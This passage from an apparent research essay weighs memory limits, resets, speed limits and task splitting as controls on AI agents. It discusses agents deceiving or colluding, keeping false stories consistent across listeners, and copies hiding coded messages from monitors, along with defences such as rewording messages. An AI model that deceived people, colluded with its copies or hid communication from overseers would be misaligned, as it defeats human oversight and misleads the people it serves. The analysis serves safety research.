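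Drexler suggests applying a fixed system to each problem without any memory of earlier ones, rather than limiting what the system knows, partly because this makes it harder for several systems to collude against their users. Unlike a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a system that makes a single decision with no knowledge of the past can't reward or punish anyone.

Drexler argues that limiting memory makes collusion harder, as does using many systems with different training, opposing roles and incomplete information. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an updated version of the argument, adds limits on which systems can communicate. The argument is weaker for two copies of the same model, which may make matching choices without communicating.

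In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose restricting planning directly. An agent that plans far ahead to maximise its reward has an incentive to deceive people and to stop them from withholding that reward. Tests may not reveal this, because a capable agent could recognise a test and behave well until it ended. They conclude that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

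They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan it expects to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. This definition, which the host read out when Michael Cohen appeared on the Center for AI Policy Podcast, doesn't mention memory, so an agent with very little memory could fit it. An agent that cared only about today's task would not, even if it remembered years of events.

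Cohen's proposal for a safer agent also restricts the agent's goals. A person talks to the agent in a sealed room, and pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before any information can leave. The agent may understand the outside world, but nothing there can affect its reward for that episode. Resetting an ordinary agent wouldn't have the same effect, because any long-term goal in its weights would survive the reset.

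### Competition and enforcement

Cohen accepts that an agent in a sealed room would be inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't interact quickly with the economy. The podcast's host, Jakub Kraus, expected businesses to build agents without such limits unless someone intervened. Businesses would also have a reason to avoid memory limits, since GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup that preserved its reasoning than with only its own notes.

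Customers are also getting used to assistants that remember them. *PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, two AI web browsers and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw among the products that keep information from earlier interactions. Some systems now let users export these stored memories and import them elsewhere. A company that removed memory from its assistant could therefore lose customers to a competitor that imported their stored history.

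Any law would need to define which systems it covers. Cohen suggests using measurable proxies for capability, and expects them to cover some harmless systems. Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, objects that limits based on training compute don't account for the planning a model does while it runs. Osogami would regulate agents by how far they operate on their own.

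A memory cap would be easy to evade. A regulator could check the context window a company advertises, but anyone can run an open-weight model with software that saves notes, and a user can paste yesterday's notes into today's conversation. The rule for resets would also have to define "task", or a developer could call a three-month project one task. Drexler acknowledges that some people may deploy AI irresponsibly or maliciously even if other developers are careful, so he argues that safety also requires strong defences.

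### What assistants store now

Ding and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of several products. ChatGPT users can view, change and delete saved memories, or turn the feature off. Users of Microsoft's Copilot can find out what it remembers. The coding agent Claude Code keeps memory files for a project, a user or an organisation. But these controls rarely let users see which earlier entries a memory came from or undo an action the memory influenced.

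The same survey reports that an audit of 2,050 real memory entries found 96% to be "silently system-created rather than user-authorized". The figure comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured only whether each entry followed an explicit request to change what was remembered. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users who donated their chat histories, and found memory entries for 65 of them. They then searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found explicit requests before 84 entries, or 4.1%.

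The 96% is therefore the share of entries for which the search found no request, but users may still have authorised them. The search could have missed requests worded differently, such as "from now on, answer me in French". According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may also save useful details without being asked, and users can review and delete them. But permission in a help page is weak evidence that people know what the system is storing.

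A rule that allowed only memories the user had asked for would have removed nearly all of the entries in the audit, while a rule that required readable memory would have removed none, because they were all in plain text. But overseers who read agents' memories will also read a good deal about the users. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the entries, and it labeled 28% of them as containing personal data as European law defines it. Two researchers checked a sample of 100, and their labels agreed with the model's 74% of the time on average.

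### Five cases

Suppose the reset happens every night, and the agent can still read ordinary business records the next morning.

| Case | Shorter window | Nightly reset | No external memory | Readable external memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A project lasting months | More rereading | Loses unrecorded reasons and promises | Often fails | Little effect |
| A false story told to one person | Little effect | Little effect if the agent can reread its messages | Little effect if the agent can reread its messages | Helps overseers who can check the truth |
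| Different false stories told to many people | More rereading | Contradictions, if conversations are separate | Contradictions, if conversations are separate | Reveals the different versions |
| Cooperation among copies | Little effect | Interrupts plans but leaves shared tendencies | Blocks messages in shared files | Reveals plans in plain language |
| A harmful act within one session | Little effect | None | Little effect | Helps only if someone reads in time |

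Rereading a project file costs little, even over months. An agent that read a 50,000-token file on each of 90 working days would process 4.5 million tokens, which would cost $45 at the price of Claude Fable 5.1. The larger problem is what the file leaves out, such as why the agent rejected an approach that now looks attractive again.

A false story told to one person is much harder to prevent. DeChant notes that an agent can deny everything without remembering anything, but a deception with many stages requires it to track what it has done and what it has reported. In a simulated experiment he cites, GPT-4 deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad. The scratchpad also gave the model room to reason, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of memory. In the database case, a reset would at most turn the agent's lie into an honest mistake, because its false reports would still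 be in the messages it had sent.

Telling different stories to different people takes more record-keeping. Ten listeners form 45 pairs who might compare what they have heard. If each pair had an independent 2% chance of doing so, there would be a 60% chance that at least one pair would. An agent that can see all ten conversations can keep its stories compatible in case listeners compare them, but an agent that sees only one conversation at a time can't. An honest agent with the same restriction may also give listeners conflicting answers. A liar can avoid most of the difficulty by telling everyone the same story.

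Copies that share a memory can cooperate over long periods, because one can leave a plan that another carries out. Shared memory is useful when a thousand subagents need the same facts, but it also spreads mistakes. Ding and colleagues warn that a corrupt entry can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because each agent trusts the store. They recommend never making information written for one user or purpose more widely available without permission. Giving each copy its own memory would contain the damage, but the copies would have to learn many of the same things separately.

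None of the four restrictions does much to prevent harm that an agent can complete in one session, such as deleting a company's backups, which may take a single command. For this kind of harm, limiting the agent's permissions matters far more than limiting its memory.

### Harms that depend on speed

Speed matters most when a harmful act has to succeed before people can respond. In *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom* (2019), Anders Sandberg discusses the effects of ever faster computing, which he calls *time compression*. One risk is that people can't control a process if their corrections arrive long after the events. At 103 tokens per second, an agent can write about 370,000 tokens in an hour, or more than 500 printed pages. An overseer who reads its notes once a day might discover a deception that has lasted for weeks, but would be too late to stop a ten-minute theft.

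Security teams faced a deadline of this kind in October 2026, after word leaked of two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Statements collected in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) give the time of the emergency fix as 14:00 UTC on October 21, and Amazon traced one attempted attack back to October 17. The security company OffSeq reports in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) that its decoy servers received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix and a different form of attack less than two and a half hours after it.

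Suppose an agent needs 20 hours to turn leaked details into a working attack. If it started on October 17, it would finish about three days before the fix. If it ran ten times slower, it would need more than eight days and would finish after the fix. A memory limit would not cause this delay if the agent could still fit the relevant code in its context window and reread the rest.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP, so a slow attacker could still find targets after the fix. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that maintainers had known of one bug for two years. An attacker who had found it independently during that time would have had little need to hurry until more people learned of it.

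The attacks did serious damage in places, but less than many had feared. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported confirmed attacks but no widespread exploitation. Corvin (2026) then reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted to these and other AI-discovered flaws.

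A speed limit that applied to everyone would also slow the defenders, who need to find flaws, write fixes and test them. Its benefit would depend on how fast attackers were compared with the people and programs trying to stop them. A limit would help most if it slowed attackers' agents without slowing defenders' tools, but attackers and defenders often use the same models.

### Splitting work among agents

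A company can divide a job among several agents with small memories that send each other messages, instead of giving one agent a large memory. In the database project, one agent might copy the tables, another count the records in the original and the copy, and another write the reports from those counts. If the copying agent lost 300 records, it could hide the loss only if the counting agent made a matching mistake or agreed to lie.

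The messages have to contain whatever the next agent needs and can't find for itself. In the delivery example with 20 forks, if one robot read the display and another made the journey, the message between them would have to carry all 20 directions, or 20 bits. An overseer might not know where to look for those bits inside a single robot, but could read them easily in a message.

Drexler would divide large projects in a similar way. Some AI systems would compete to propose plans, people would choose among them with advice from other systems, specialised agents would carry out the steps, and separate systems would monitor the work. Drexler argues that merging these roles into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks and would only seem simpler. He would allow a very capable model to fill any of these roles. The website Keep The Future Human proposes a stricter version, in which no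 single component comes close to general human-level AI and only the combined system is highly capable.

Dividing the work produces a lot of text to inspect. If a thousand agents each sent ten messages of 200 tokens a day, they would produce two million tokens, or about 3,000 printed pages. People could read only a sample, so other programs would have to check most of it.

A message can also carry a hidden meaning in its choice of words, like the Hangman host's greeting. Two copies of a model might settle on a code in which twelve choices, each between two equally natural words, pick out one word from a list of 4,096. A program that reworded every message before delivering it would destroy most such codes, though it might occasionally change a detail that the next agent needed.
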